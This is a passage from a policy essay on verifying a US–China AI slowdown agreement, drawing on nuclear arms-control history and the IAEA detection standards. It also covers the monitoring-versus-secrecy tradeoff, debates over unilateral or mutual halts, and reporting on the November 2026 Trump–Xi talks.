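Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give warning. He also regards training compute as a temporary measure, because a model can gain new abilities by using more compute when it answers, without a new training run to declare.

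### How much cheating inspectors must be able to find

American negotiators faced the same problem in nuclear arms control. They called verification "adequate", and later "effective", if it would detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Under this standard, a treaty could still be useful even if a small violation went undetected. Applying it still required judgements about which violations were significant and how early they had to be detected.

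The IAEA sets numbers for how much missing nuclear material matters and how quickly inspectors should detect the loss. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount a state would need for one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The detection goals reflect how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to notice a loss within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months for plutonium in spent fuel and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

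Critics consider these quantities too large because the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designs needed less. Still, a published standard lets governments argue about a number and work out what the inspections would miss.

An AI standard could specify a number of hidden chips, a deadline for finding them and a probability of success. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. On MIRI's assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach this total in about four months and 100,000 in about 12 days. A 90 per cent chance of finding 10,000 hidden chips within three months would be good enough for the smaller cluster, but the larger one could finish its run well before the deadline. The deadline would therefore have to be shorter for larger clusters, though these are also easier to find.

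Such a standard would go out of date much faster than the IAEA's. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model may fall by two-thirds in a year.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might need to visit the site, where they could also spy.

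An invented example illustrates what was at stake. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, of which 5 were secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random, three visits would have a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Scientists could estimate such odds, but governments had to decide whether a 28 per cent risk of discovery would deter a cheat, and whether four more visits were worth the extra exposure to spies.

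The talks failed to produce a full ban. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

Daley draws on a history by Nancy Gallagher, who found that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions on verification but leaves more than one. Real technical doubts can also serve a political purpose. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, for example, one doubt was that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed conditions that would make this easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. An opponent of an AI agreement could similarly assume that small clusters or distributed training would make evasion easy,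 since any monitoring system would miss some amount of computing.

#### The missile gap

Demanding near-certainty can lead a government to overestimate a rival, which carries its own risks. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about Soviet missile production, and Soviet secrecy made his claims hard to check. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the supposed "missile gap".

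In September 1961, once American satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. The United States was already ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a huge force of its own. Robert McNamara, who ran the Pentagon through most of this build-up, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

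The same mistake is possible with AI. If Washington assumed that China had 10 months of undisclosed capability when it had none, the left-hand side of the decision rule would be 8 − 10 = −2. No monitoring system could be fast enough to satisfy the rule, and the United States would be racing a country that was actually 8 months behind. Beijing would see American companies speeding up and have a reason to do the same. Underestimating a rival can be just as harmful, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed, so officials can't solve the problem by always assuming the best or the worst.

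### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

The American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a theory of why arms control is so rare. Each state has to see enough of its rival's forces to be confident of compliance, but what it sees may also help it in a war. The host state therefore has a limit on how much monitoring it can safely allow. A deal is possible only if:

minimum monitoring needed for assurance ≤ maximum monitoring the host can safely allow

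In an agreement between equals, this has to hold in both directions.

After the Gulf War, Iraq's government feared that inspections would expose it to attack, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A government that was complying could have had the same fear, so resistance to inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

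Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have also compared missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. Inspectors can recognise a large cluster of chips, but the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and intelligence analysis. Checking how its owners use it could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work.

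Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also find secrets in harmless-looking data. For instance, a series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The host therefore shares less, and the remaining uncertainty gives the agreement's domestic opponents grounds to demand more monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

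Better monitoring software can make a deal impossible. Suppose inspectors need 40 units of data and the host can safely allow 50, so the two sides can agree. With better software, the inspectors need only 30 units, but they can learn so much from each one that the host will allow only 25, and the two sides can no longer agree.

The result depends on which number falls further, and Daley has no measurements of either. If engineers build a device that reports only whether a site has complied, the host may be able to allow more monitoring. Daley warns of a loop that could occur, but the size of its effect is unknown.

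#### Daley's remedies

Daley first proposes "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else it could reveal, and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Technical staff would test how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, though not against a hostile state. An intelligence service could still combine the permitted answers with satellite images and other information of its own.

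He also wants the parties to investigate ways of cheating before opponents raise them. Testers would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who funds them, repeat each other's work and report margins of error. A security-cleared panel that both governments trust would handle the most sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions, so that the details don't help anyone cheat. A government that wanted more access would then have to point to a tested weakness.

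Daley's model for this is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that governments later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. He also wants monitoring during training, quick challenges and penalties that increase in steps. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after engineers have copied the finished model, they are too late to prevent anything.

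Some engineers are already working on this approach. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists narrow claims that a state might prove, such as that certain chips are running only finished models, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is building a trial system that re-runs samples of work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish the results, including failures. Both companies stand to gain if governments buy verification equipment, so the published failures will be more informative than the companies' optimistic claims.

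### Disagreements about slowing down

Amodei wants to deal with the uncertainty by keeping the American lead as large as possible. In a passage that Qian quotes, he argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because Chinese projects that didn't slow down would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore supports tighter chip export controls and action against distillation. His plan works only if the US government can measure its lead with some confidence, and if the controls slow China more than they help it by encouraging it to build its own chips.

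Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured suggested "the larger, the better". Whatever the evaluations find, Americans who fear losing to China can point to its electricity, engineers or data. If she is right, better measurements won't make a slowdown more likely.

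A government could prove her wrong by announcing in advance how large a lead it needs. The decision rule is one way to calculate this. The government would also need to commit to a method for estimating China's undisclosed capability, because otherwise nervous officials could respond to any growth in the measured lead by raising their estimate by the same amount.

#### Slowing down without an agreement

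ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, or would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American advances. By its estimate, counting the models that American companies hold back would add about two months.

Limits on compute or on the use of AI to automate AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability requires a multiple of the compute used for the last. Similarly, under the formula for pooled chips with g = 15, companies that gave up half their compute would fall back by about 3 months.

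Delaying releases might not reduce the American lead. Suppose following American advances saves Chinese developers six months. If American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, those developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries' best systems hardly changes.

The argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following, which new defences against distillation may soon test. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that these defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Developers can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes. If the defences hold and Chinese models keep improving at the same pace, ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months is probably too high.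 Theft is another weakness, because a state that stole a leading model's weights could close most of the gap at once.

mtslive's *America First* makes the related point that a slowdown needs China's cooperation only if China would otherwise overtake. The case for acting alone is weaker if the aim is to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. China could reach a dangerous level later than the United States would have and still reach it.

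#### A mutual halt

For that reason, MIRI wants both countries to halt together. If superintelligence could cause human extinction whoever built it, an American lead would offer little protection. The first term of the decision rule would then be the distance in months between the best known model and the danger level. If the danger is 24 months away, 4 months of undisclosed capability leave 20, well over the 5 months needed for detection and response. If it is 8 months away, only 4 remain and the rule fails, as before.

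MIRI's proposal depends on the danger being as great as MIRI believes, on inspectors finding hidden chips, and on both governments wanting a halt enough to accept the inspections. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that, at known sites, inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the equipment could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a less demanding case for the two countries to give safety research more time.

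#### The Chinese suspicion of containment

Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), republished from China's state-run Global Times, quotes several Chinese commentators who see American talk of a slowdown as a way to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, says American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep running. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thinks the companies use runaway AI as an excuse because their huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead.

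The containment argument has some evidence behind it, since Amodei's plan would both slow American companies and tighten chip controls on China. A cap that froze both countries where they stood would also preserve the American lead. But Ma's prediction that no company will slow down was already doubtful when Global Times published it in September 2026, because OpenAI had paused some training that summer over safety concerns. Washington could weaken the containment argument by accepting a limit that restricted its own most advanced companies first and let China verify it. The argument would be harder to answer if the chip controls kept tightening during the negotiations.

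Chinese state media have also carried more hopeful views. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke with people involved in both countries and concluded in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months earlier.

### The talks after the Shenzhen meeting

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they did not announce any limit on training, compute or capability, or any way to verify one. Their officials had spent two months working on more modest arrangements.

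The talks began when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Within a week the governments had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their statements, which are almost identical except that the US version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

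Yuyuan Tantian suggested filling some of these gaps at the next round. The two countries would agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report one. A working channel could shorten the decision rule's time to respond, since officials could demand an explanation at once. It would do little to shorten the time to detect, because a state that was cheating would not report itself.

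Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Shared testing methods could still help later by making American and Chinese results easier to compare.

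On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. This could cut off some of the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese developers were estimated to rent abroad. It might also make Chinese AI harder to monitor if the work moves to sites inside China, because the owners of the foreign data centres can see how customers use the chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

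In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi took different positions on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi wanted the countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting includes a promise of more cooperation on AI but no specific measures.

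The day after the meeting, Bessent announced something closer to a limit. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, which he saw as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

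This understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The article also says it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

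TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding. Monitoring would be very hard, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation without reading it is technically involved, and an army could switch off the approval step in a war without changing the model. The understanding restricts how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to develop whatever they like.

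In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published in Caixin five days after the meeting, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Safety tests before release would be a smaller step than a cap, and Bessent had already put the exchange of testing methods on the agenda. But a rule that applies only at release would not cover a model that a state never intends to release.

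UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's second round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
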